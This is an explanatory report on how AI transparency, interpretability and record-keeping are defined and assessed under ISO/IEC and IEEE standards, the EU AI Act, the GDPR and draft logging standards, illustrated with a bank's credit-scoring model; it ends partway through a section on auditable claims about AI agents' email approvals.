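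The organisation must conduct internal audits "at planned intervals", with no fixed maximum interval. The audits check whether the management system meets the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether it works in practice. The organisation chooses the auditors, who may be its own staff, but must ensure the process is objective and impartial. The results go to "relevant managers", and the clause does not require publication. An internal auditor at the bank might find that staff had skipped a planned test of the loan officers' understanding, and the bank would have to deal with the failure. The auditor might have nothing to report if the bank had never planned such a test.

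The standard's one explicit reproducibility requirement is that the organisation must design its risk assessment so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". It has no similar requirement for explanations. Two teams at the bank should therefore be able to reach comparable conclusions about the risk of an unexplained refusal, but the standard has no test for whether they would agree that a given refusal letter is clear.

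An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, not its AI models. For example, one bank might show loan officers only a neural network's score and the cutoff, while another bank using the same network also gives them the main factors and tests whether they understand them. Both banks could be certified. The organisation sets the boundaries of the management system and can include only part of its business, so a bank's certificate might not cover its lending department. A customer would need to check the certificate's scope. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, but it does not make the certificates product tests.

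### Grading the system itself

IEEE had earlier adopted the principle that the basis of a system's decision "should always be discoverable". According to IEEE, the group that drafted 7001 grew out of a recommendation made alongside that principle. The standard uses a scale instead of an absolute requirement. IEEE (2021) describes the standard's purpose as setting "measurable, testable levels of transparency", almost the same phrase that UNESCO used.

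*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) described the scale while the standard was still a draft. The scale has separate levels for five groups: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group's levels run from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level from 1 upwards has a requirement, and the assessor determines whether the system demonstrably meets it. A buyer can also use the scale to specify the levels a new system must reach.

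Level 1 covers measures that a well-designed system would already have had in 2021 or that a developer could easily have added. Some higher levels call for techniques that were then still being researched. The requirements differ by group. A safety certifier starts with documents showing how the developer tested the system, and at higher levels may need the source code and details of the training data. For bystanders, the first requirement is that the system identify itself as a machine, and later requirements add warnings about the data it collects.

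The drafters give loan recommendation systems as one example of what the standard covers. If the neural network's end user is a loan officer who sees only a score of "58" and has no instructions, the system is at level 0. A clear user guide would plausibly bring it to level 1. Winfield and colleagues illustrate greater transparency with a care robot that can answer "why did you do that?", and a still higher level with one that can answer "what would you do if I fell down?". The equivalent questions for the loan officer are "Why did this applicant score 58?" and "What would the score be with half the debts?"

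The second question is easier for the neural network. The bank can change the debts, rerun the application and see the new score, but answering the first question accurately requires some way to find out what lowered the original score. A scale that suits robots may therefore put the steps in the wrong order for a scoring model. If each level builds on the one below, as Winfield and colleagues describe for bystanders, the network would get no credit for the second question until the bank could also answer the first.

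At the bottom of the scale, an investigator cannot reconstruct what happened. Towards the top, the investigator has a detailed timeline and ideally a record of the system's internal decision process. The first bank's logs would let an investigator establish the sequence of events but not the reasons for the score. If the smaller bank ran its scorecard as a simple program, an investigator could establish the reasons but not the sequence of events. These placements are estimates, since a formal assessment would apply the exact requirement for each level.

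| System | For a loan officer | For an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with logs | 0, or 1 with a good user guide | Around the middle: the events are clear, the reasons are not |
| Scorecard without records | Near the top: the officer can answer both questions from the card | 0: nobody can establish which points the bank used |

Averaging the two columns would be misleading, and the standard's separate scales avoid this. However, they make it important to put people in the right group. A loan applicant never operates the system, so an assessor might treat the applicant as a bystander, and the early levels for bystanders don't involve giving reasons. ISO/IEC TS 6254, by contrast, uses a loan applicant as its example of an end user.

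Assessors should agree on some of the tests, such as whether a system has a function that answers "why?" They may disagree about the answer it gives, because IEEE 7001 counts information as transparent only if it is honest, relevant to the causes of the decision and meaningful to the person who receives it. This rules out a program that prints false reasons, which would have met the formal definition of explainability in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*. But to enforce the rule, an assessor needs to know the true reasons, which are hard to find for a neural network. Winfield and colleagues demonstrated the method on fictional systems, so their examples show how an assessment proceeds but not whether independent assessors would agree.

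VDE SPEC 90012 grades products differently, by breaking down a value, such as transparency, into criteria, then indicators, and finally "observables", which an assessor can look for in the product or its documents. At the bank, for example, transparency might lead to a criterion about training data, then to an indicator of whether the bank recorded where the data came from. The observable could be a record for every dataset, for some of them or for none. This should make disagreements easier to locate, because two assessors can compare their answers at each step. Genovesi and colleagues gave this document more "unclear" ratings than any other in their comparison, which is a reason for caution. However, they examined what the text covers and did not test whether assessors grade products consistently.

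It is unclear how widely companies use either scheme. In one documented use of IEEE 7001, researchers designed the transparent version of a service robot for the 2024 data set *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*. Following the standard's specifications for non-expert users and bystanders, they had the robot give people more and better information, supported by gestures, and put signs in the room. This shows that designers can turn the standard into concrete features, though the researchers used it to set up an experiment, not to certify the robot.

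## What does the EU AI Act require people to be able to interpret?

The EU's AI Act binds everyone within its scope, unlike ISO, IEC and IEEE standards, which bind only those who adopt them. Three of its articles concern people's ability to understand an AI system's output. Article 13 is for the organisation that uses the system, Article 14 for the staff who oversee it, and Article 86 for the people affected by decisions made with it. All three apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those in the categories subject to the Act's main technical requirements. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, one of these categories includes credit scoring.

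The Act divides most duties between a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it under its own authority. The bank that built its own neural network is both. The duties are easier to tell apart if the bank bought the network from a software vendor. The vendor is then the provider, the bank is the deployer, its loan officers are the overseers and the applicants are the affected people. The Act covers only machine-based systems that infer their outputs from their inputs, so it almost certainly doesn't cover the smaller bank's index card.

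| Provision | Who owes it | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions for use |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The people who oversee the system | The means to interpret its output correctly |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | People subject to its decisions | Notice that a high-risk system is in use |
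| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | People adversely affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Whoever controls the processing of the data | The person the data describe | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision |

### Article 13: what the vendor owes the bank

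The first paragraph of Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they are "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (European Commission, *Article 13*, official online text as of July 2026). The Act does not define "interpret". It specifies only that the type and degree of transparency must be appropriate for helping the provider and deployer meet their obligations under Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems.

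The second paragraph requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers, and the third lists their contents. The vendor must always state the network's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. Two assessors could easily agree on whether the instructions contain an accuracy figure but disagree about whether a loan officer would find the explanation of it comprehensible.

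The two items closest to interpretability apply only "where applicable". The first is a description of the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The second is information that enables deployers to interpret the output. The first seems to require the vendor to describe any explanation function the network has, but not to build one. A vendor could try to read the second the same way and leave the information out. But the design requirement in the first paragraph has no such condition, so the bank must be able to interpret the output whatever the vendor decides is applicable.

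The first two paragraphs of Article 13 require that deployers, who by definition use the system in a professional capacity, be able to interpret its output and understand its instructions. According to Recital 72, the transparency requirement is meant to "help deployers to fulfil their obligations". Article 13 mentions the people affected by a decision only as a subject of the instructions, which must, "when appropriate", describe how well the system performs for particular groups. Some academic papers nevertheless credit the article with giving affected people explanations. This misreading may come from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which called deployers "users", a word readers could easily take to include the public. The Commission still lists "transparency and information provisions for users" among the standards it has requested.

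Article 13 can still help a loan applicant indirectly, since the bank cannot explain a score that it doesn't understand. But this help is uncertain, because the transparency it requires depends on the obligations in Section 3, and the duty to explain decisions to affected people is in Article 86, in a different chapter. A vendor could argue that its network is transparent enough for loan officers to use properly, and that explaining decisions to applicants is the bank's responsibility. A court might well read the two articles together, but a cautious bank would use its contract to require the vendor to provide the information it needs.

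### What "interpret" could mean

Suppose the vendor states in the instructions that 80 out of 100 past applicants who scored 58 repaid their loans, and that the network is less accurate for people under 25. A loan officer can then interpret a score of 58, in the sense of knowing what it means and how far to trust it, without knowing why a particular applicant got it.

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025), a paper for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), argues that the first kind of understanding is usually enough. It concludes that transparency about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations "can generally also satisfy requirements for the interpretation of AI system outputs". Instructions could build on model cards, which are short standardised documents that describe what a model is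 for and how well it performs. The instructions should also explain how the rest of the system processes the data, because the deployer may not see the model's raw output. For example, the bank's software might round the score or combine it with a fraud check.

Schnurr would require more only where an analysis of a particular field, such as lending, shows a need for it. The options would then be an intrinsically interpretable model or a post hoc explanation. Such an analysis would have to account for the limits of these techniques and for what they cost. Schnurr holds that interpretable models regularly predict less accurately, because a simpler model captures less of a complex pattern. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project. CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

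The words "where applicable" favour this reading, because Parliament and the Council would hardly have made the items on explanation and interpretation conditional if every system had to give reasons for its outputs. But the Act lists the level of accuracy and the information for interpreting outputs as separate items, which counts against this reading. If the first generally satisfied the second, the second would be largely redundant. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, takes the items on explanation more literally and says that explainability techniques directly provide the information those items call for. That makes these techniques one way to comply, but it doesn't make them compulsory.

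Schnurr's reading therefore seems defensible as the minimum that Article 13 requires. It is also more practical, because an assessor can check a table of repayment rates against test data much more easily than they can check an explanation of a neural network's reasons.

### Article 14: interpreting correctly

The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system, when technically feasible, or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the vendor might put a warning on the screen for unusual applications and tell the bank to have a second officer review a sample of refusals.

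The system must reach the deployer in such a form that overseers can do five things:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

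The word "correctly" in Article 14, which is absent from Article 13's design requirement, implies that an interpretation can be wrong. For example, a loan officer who reads a score of 58 as a 58% chance of repayment is wrong if 80 out of 100 applicants with that score repay. The bank could test its officers on this. Article 14 also lists understanding the system's limitations separately from interpreting its output correctly, which suggests that a good account of the limitations may not be enough.

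The purpose of oversight supports the same conclusion, at least in lending. If the network deducts 20 points for living in a certain district, the risk to fundamental rights is discrimination. An officer who sees only a score and a table of repayment rates cannot detect the deduction in an individual case, and may be unable to rerun the application with a different district. To oversee a system like this one in the way Article 14 describes, an officer probably needs some information about the reasons for a score.

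Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to do the five things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it is unclear which interpretation tools count as "available". If only tools in the product count, a vendor can lower its own standard by supplying none. If tools in the state of the art count, the vendor has to keep up with research. The vendor must also only enable oversight, not guarantee that each officer reaches the right interpretation, and whether oversight works in practice is an empirical question.

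The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Article 86: what the bank owes the applicant

Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can obtain from the AI system's deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Legislators added this article after the Commission's original proposal, which had no rights for affected individuals, according to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024).

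The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as lending, recruitment and education. The decision must also have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on the person, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition depends on the applicant's view, so the bank cannot dismiss a request merely because it thinks the refusal was harmless. The right does not cover Annex III systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A patient may therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis.

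It is less clear how much the AI system has to contribute to the decision. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" its output, while the recital, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 171*, reads "based mainly upon". If a loan officer weighs the score with an interview and an employer's letter, the applicant seems to have a right under the article but perhaps not under the recital. A recital cannot override an article, so the bank would be unwise to rely on the recital's narrower wording.

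The article also does not say how deep the explanation must go. The bank might write: "Our system gave your application 58 points. We refuse applications below 70. The main factor was your debts." The first two sentences explain the system's role reasonably well. The third gives a main element of the decision but leaves out the district. Explaining "the decision taken" does not obviously require explaining the model, and a bank could claim that the main element of its decision was simply the score. But the recital says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant cannot contest discrimination with only a score.

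Affected people first need to know that a high-risk system was involved. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell them, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* sets out. Article 86 then gives them a right to obtain an explanation, but they have to ask for it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful and actionable, and for a link to enforcement and redress. Austria's social ministry has already commissioned a manual for businesses, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), which includes a section on answering requests.

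### The data-protection route

Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. The main overlap is with the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, whose Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

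The EU Court of Justice addressed the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet for the logic behind the assessment, and an administrative court in Vienna later referred the case to the Court of Justice.

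The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the processing meets this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

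Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to withhold information outright. A company that relies on trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

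The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard than ISO/IEC TS 6254, which allows an explanation for a layperson to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness. A refusal letter that mentioned the applicant's debts but not the larger deduction for the district would poorly describe the principles the bank actually applied. The Court's suggestion about different data complicates this, because "Without your debts you would have scored 73" is true and tells the applicant how to get the loan, but leaves out the district. To be safe, the bank would have to add that the same application from another district would have scored 78.

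The two laws also differ in who must explain a decision. In the Austrian case, the credit agency owed the explanation, although the phone company had refused the contract. The Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Under Article 86, the applicant asks the deployer, the organisation that made the decision.

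If the bank's system refuses every applicant who scores below 70 without human involvement, the GDPR right applies and Article 86 adds little, except perhaps an account of the system's role. If loan officers genuinely decide and the score is one consideration among several, the GDPR right may not apply, and Article 86 matters most in this case.

### Explanations that come with instructions

The explanation the Court suggested is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows how such an explanation can be true but misleading.

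In one example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. It tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old earning $50,000, and a complicated model might refuse a 34-year-old earning $55,000 with the same balance. It might even refuse someone with $16,000 in the account. The applicant would assume otherwise, but she has no way to check.

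Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into mathematical conditions. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of an applicant with features *x*, and let *t* be the score needed for a loan. The suggested change leads to a point *x*′ with *f*(*x*′) ≥ *t*. The suggestion is stable if there are lower limits *l* and upper limits *u* around *x*′ such that *f*(*x*) ≥ *t* for every *x* between them. The applicant's plan would work if, for example, the limits were 30 to 36 for age, $48,000 to $60,000 for income and $13,500 to $20,000 for savings. The second condition, monotonicity, holds for a feature if increasing it by any amount never turns an approval within these limits into a refusal. The third condition is that the same advice works for similar applicants.

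An explanation card states in plain language which of these conclusions are safe. Günther and colleagues present a card for a model trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). It advises an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The advice also holds for savings above 100 DM, but only if the applicant does not open a checking account. Changes in housing or other credits don't affect the advice, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The warning about the checking account is particularly useful because someone opening a savings account at a bank might easily open both.

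Günther and colleagues say this shifts responsibility from the user of an explanation to its provider, who has to make clear what a reader can and cannot conclude. They also argue that the cards could help to meet the AI Act's transparency and explainability obligations. The obligation a card helps to meet depends on its intended reader. Their loan card addresses the applicant, so it would help the bank with Article 86. To help the vendor with Article 13, the card would need to address loan officers, and the vendor would have to supply it or build a function that generates it. Such a function would also be an interpretation tool of the kind Article 14 mentions.

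The proposal makes one part of "interpret" testable. Two assessors could sample applicants within the limits stated on a card and check whether the model approves them all. One refusal would prove the card wrong, but the sample could miss errors. The example uses a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no tests, so the limits are relatively easy to extract. They would be harder to establish for a large neural network and might be too narrow to be useful. The limits on the card also hold only if the bank is still using the same model when the applicant returns.

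### Where the detail is supposed to come from

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards for ten areas, including transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text, and Commission representatives attend its meetings only as observers.

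After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that citation. An annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, so a vendor could look up "correctly interpret" and find out what to build or document.

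For now, the vendor would find little guidance. CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, on quality management systems for providers. The Commission requested it because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. EN 18286 covers a provider's internal processes, so it does not determine what a loan officer must be able to understand.

The European standards on transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3, whose clause 5.6 covers interpretation tools) are still drafts. Until CEN and CENELEC finish them, providers have to work out for themselves whether performance tables are enough or whether overseers also need reasons for a system's outputs.

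EN 18286 does not seem to have been cited in the Official Journal either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after 24 July 2026, lists the milestones achieved under the Act but no citation of any standard.

### The new dates

In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. National governments were also late in appointing the authorities that supervise AI systems. The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to these delays and to late guidance.

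Sources give different adoption dates for this regulation because the process had several steps. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists 8 July as the date of signature, which is also the date in the regulation's title. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Commission had proposed making the start depend on when the standards were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. If prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18229-3 are still unfinished in December 2027, the vendor will have to comply without them.

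The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the regulation's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained more time, which is accurate for interpretability.

The regulation postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it keeps the Act's general starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives as 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether any system yet counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86.

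A transitional rule in the amended Act seems to lead to the same result. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the new starting date, the Act applies to those who provide or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. This rule covers any credit-scoring system that a bank uses before December 2027. On this reading, applicants have no right they can enforce under Article 86 until then, and a bank that keeps its existing network unchanged could remain outside all three articles for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Until Article 86 applies, a refused applicant who wants an explanation has to rely on the GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling.

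## What records must an AI system keep?

Nobody can check the explanation of a past loan refusal without records of what the system did at the time. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires technical documentation, which describes how the provider designed and tested the system, and logs, which show how it ran. The Act is clear about who must keep these records but does not specify most of what a log must contain. The European standard prEN 18229-1 and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 should fill part of that gap, but both were unfinished in autumn 2026.

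### Documents, logs and how long they last

Under Article 11, the provider must prepare the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to assess this (Springlex, *Article 11 Technical documentation*, 2024). Annex IV of the text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2024) lists the minimum contents, including the general logic of the algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need to interpret the outputs.

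Two assessors would agree on whether the vendor's file contains a signed test report, but they could disagree on whether it describes the system's "general logic". The vendor could write that its network learned from past loans which applicants are likely to repay. That is true of almost every credit model, and no one would learn from it if the network lowered an applicant's score because of their district.

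The July 2026 regulation that postponed the high-risk rules also amended Article 11. Small and medium-sized companies could already submit the Annex IV elements in simplified form, and the amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The regulation did not change the wording on records in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26.

Article 12 deals with logs. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

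- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor its operation.

Article 12 gives a fixed list of log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. An assessor could check each of these items. Article 12 has no such list for credit scoring and does not mention individual outputs. A bank might therefore argue that a routine refusal is not a relevant event, but the argument would be weak, because a bank that keeps no scores could hardly notice if they began to drift.

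Article 12 also requires only that a system be *able* to record events. The duties to keep logs cover logs the system has generated, and no article expressly requires the bank to leave logging switched on. However, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must explain, where relevant, how to collect and store the logs.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
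| Technical documentation and related papers (Article 18) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Logs under the provider's control (Article 19) | Provider | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Logs under the deployer's control (Article 26) | Deployer | The same |

Springlex's *Article 18 Documentation keeping* (2024) lists the related documents, which include the documentation of the quality management system and the provider's declaration that the system conforms to EU law. These duties start on the same postponed dates as Articles 13 and 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*. Either the vendor or the bank must keep the logs, depending on who controls them. That is probably the bank if the network runs on the bank's own servers, and probably the vendor if the vendor offers it as an online service.

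The difference between ten years and six months matters if a refused applicant complains a year later. An auditor could still read how the vendor designed and tested the network, but the log of that refusal might be gone. Six months may not always be enough for the bank, because the period must also suit the system's purpose, and a loan can run for years. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, requires providers that are financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs with their financial services documentation. Article 26 has a parallel rule for deployers.

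A written retention policy is also not enough if nobody can find the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Traceability in the European draft

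CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18229-1 to support Article 12. The May 2026 draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability generally and then more narrowly for the purposes of Article 12. Under the narrower definition, someone must be able to use the system's automatically generated logs to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

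An auditor could apply this criterion fairly easily at the bank. Suppose the vendor sold version 3.2 of the network for consumer loans. If every log entry includes the version number and the type of loan, an authority can see whether the bank replaced the network with version 3.3 or began using it for mortgages.

This would not show the authority that anything was wrong with the district deduction. If version 3.2 already deducted 20 points for the district when the vendor sold it, a log of those deductions would confirm that the system was working as sold.

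The draft defines an "event" as any change in the state of the system or its circumstances. Its examples include a new sensor reading and a fall in prediction accuracy. An expected change that fails to happen also counts. For example, if a second loan officer is supposed to confirm unusual refusals within a day, a missing confirmation would be an event. The system could log it only if its designers had defined in advance what should happen.

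The draft sorts the events to log into five classes. The examples in the right-hand column apply these classes to the bank and are not from the draft.

| Class of event | What the lending system might log |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situations relevant to a system "presenting a risk" | A sudden rise in refusals in one district |
| Other hazardous situations that can threaten health, safety or fundamental rights | A score for an application with no income figure |
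| Possible substantial modifications | A new version of the network |
| Events for the provider's monitoring after sale | A fall in the share of high scorers who repay |
| Events that help the deployer monitor operation | A loan officer overriding the score |

Separate clauses on remote biometric identification expand on the four items in Article 12.

CEN's draft fixes the purposes of logging, the classes of event and a procedure for choosing events within each class. To decide how much traceability is appropriate to the system's purpose, the provider must compare the hazardous situations it has identified with a table of "traceability levels", which links characteristics of the hazard to additional requirements. If the harm is irreversible, for example, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

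This could require keeping logs for much longer than the Act's six months. If discrimination by district only shows up when someone compares two years of refusals, the logs would have to last at least two years. But the requirement depends on whether the provider judges the harm to be irreversible. The vendor might say it isn't, because a refused applicant can apply again, though an applicant who lost a house while waiting for a second decision would probably disagree. Two assessors could also reasonably disagree about this, and they would then reach different conclusions about how long the draft requires logs to be kept.

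The provider's duty to monitor a system after sale has also become less uniform. The Commission was to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but the European Parliament and Council replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Two providers of similar networks may therefore monitor different things and log different events to do so.

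### The international draft behind it

The European draft, prEN 18229-1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so at least some of that standard's content counts as part of the European requirements. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO and IEC develop the technical content, and the European standard fits it into the legal framework. A vendor that wanted to follow prEN 18229-1 would therefore need both documents, as well as the European standards on quality management and risk management, which the draft also lists as normative references.

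ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 24970 that went to a vote in November 2025, defines auditability as the capability of collecting evidence about the operation and use of an AI system and making it available for an audit. The ISO/IEC vocabularies discussed earlier do not define the term. ISO and IEC took the definition from a vocabulary for cloud computing and replaced "cloud service" with "AI system". The definition does not mention explanations, which supports the view of Verma and colleagues that a system can be auditable without being explainable.

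Three kinds of event trigger a log entry. The first is an event in normal operation, such as a user's request, its outcome or a software error. The second is a detection by automated monitoring, which may find unwanted bias, unfamiliar inputs or a gradual change in the model's behaviour. The third is an intervention by a human overseer. The district deduction would trigger a bias entry only if the vendor had built a monitor that compares districts, although an auditor could still look for a pattern in the logged outcomes.

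The draft requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system detects, which of them count as relevant and which it logs, but it does not set a threshold. An auditor reconstructing a single loan needs to link entries from separate logs. The draft requires logging to make such links possible only if they are necessary for managing risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could leave the logs unconnected by showing that one of these conditions is not met.

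The traceability clause only recommends timestamps ("should"), though it requires them to be suitably accurate. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same draft, lists timestamps among what logs "must capture", along with error codes, recovery steps and component identifiers. The summary may reflect the separate clause on required information, or it may be stricter than the text it describes. The difference matters to auditors because without times it is hard to tell whether an officer approved a refusal before or after the letter went out.

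Documentation is the main check on the provider's discretion. As applicable, the provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. It must also describe what happens when the log runs out of memory. Suppose the provider writes that it logs only refusals because approvals harm nobody. An auditor could reply that comparing refusal rates between districts requires records of approvals too. The draft does not settle this argument, but it makes the provider put its reasoning in writing, where others can challenge it.

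VDE notes that the draft does not require a fixed format for logs, and its annex gives only an example data structure. Two banks could record the same facts so differently that an auditor would need separate software to analyse each bank's logs.

Neither standard was finished by the end of September 2026. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed in February, and Smith reported in June that the text had reached its final draft. ISO's project record has listed it at stage 50.20, the start of the final ballot, since 28 August. CEN's draft went out for comment on 28 May, and CEN-CENELEC listed it as "Under Approval" on 29 September. Its planned publication date is 30 May 2027, and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is due two weeks later. If both are published on time, the vendor will have about six months to apply them before the high-risk rules take effect for credit scoring. Following the drafts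 now does not give the vendor a presumption of conformity.

### Which records would settle a claim?

Even a complete set of logs may not answer the question an auditor is asking. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, approach the problem from the other end and start with the claim. They write about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending emails. Companies make claims about these agents, for example that they log every action or that a person approves every email. For Zhao and colleagues, such a claim is auditable only if someone has specified four elements before looking at the evidence:

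- the policy the agent must follow, including its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records required, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of the four elements. An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that has them all. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action met the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

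The approach comes from professional assurance, where before accepting a job an accountant checks that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained. Zhao and colleagues leave out some things accountants would include, such as sampling and rules on the auditor's independence.

### The email case

In their worked case, a firm has an agent that reads a folder of documents, summarises it and emails documents to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues narrow this to the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March 2026, the email met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a "grant" before the email is sent. The grant is a digital permission that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. One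 grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, an authorization server's record of the grants, and a mail gateway's record of deliveries. Every external email must pass through the gateway. The case then covers five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
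| B | All three records agree on one email and its approved grant | This email met the policy |
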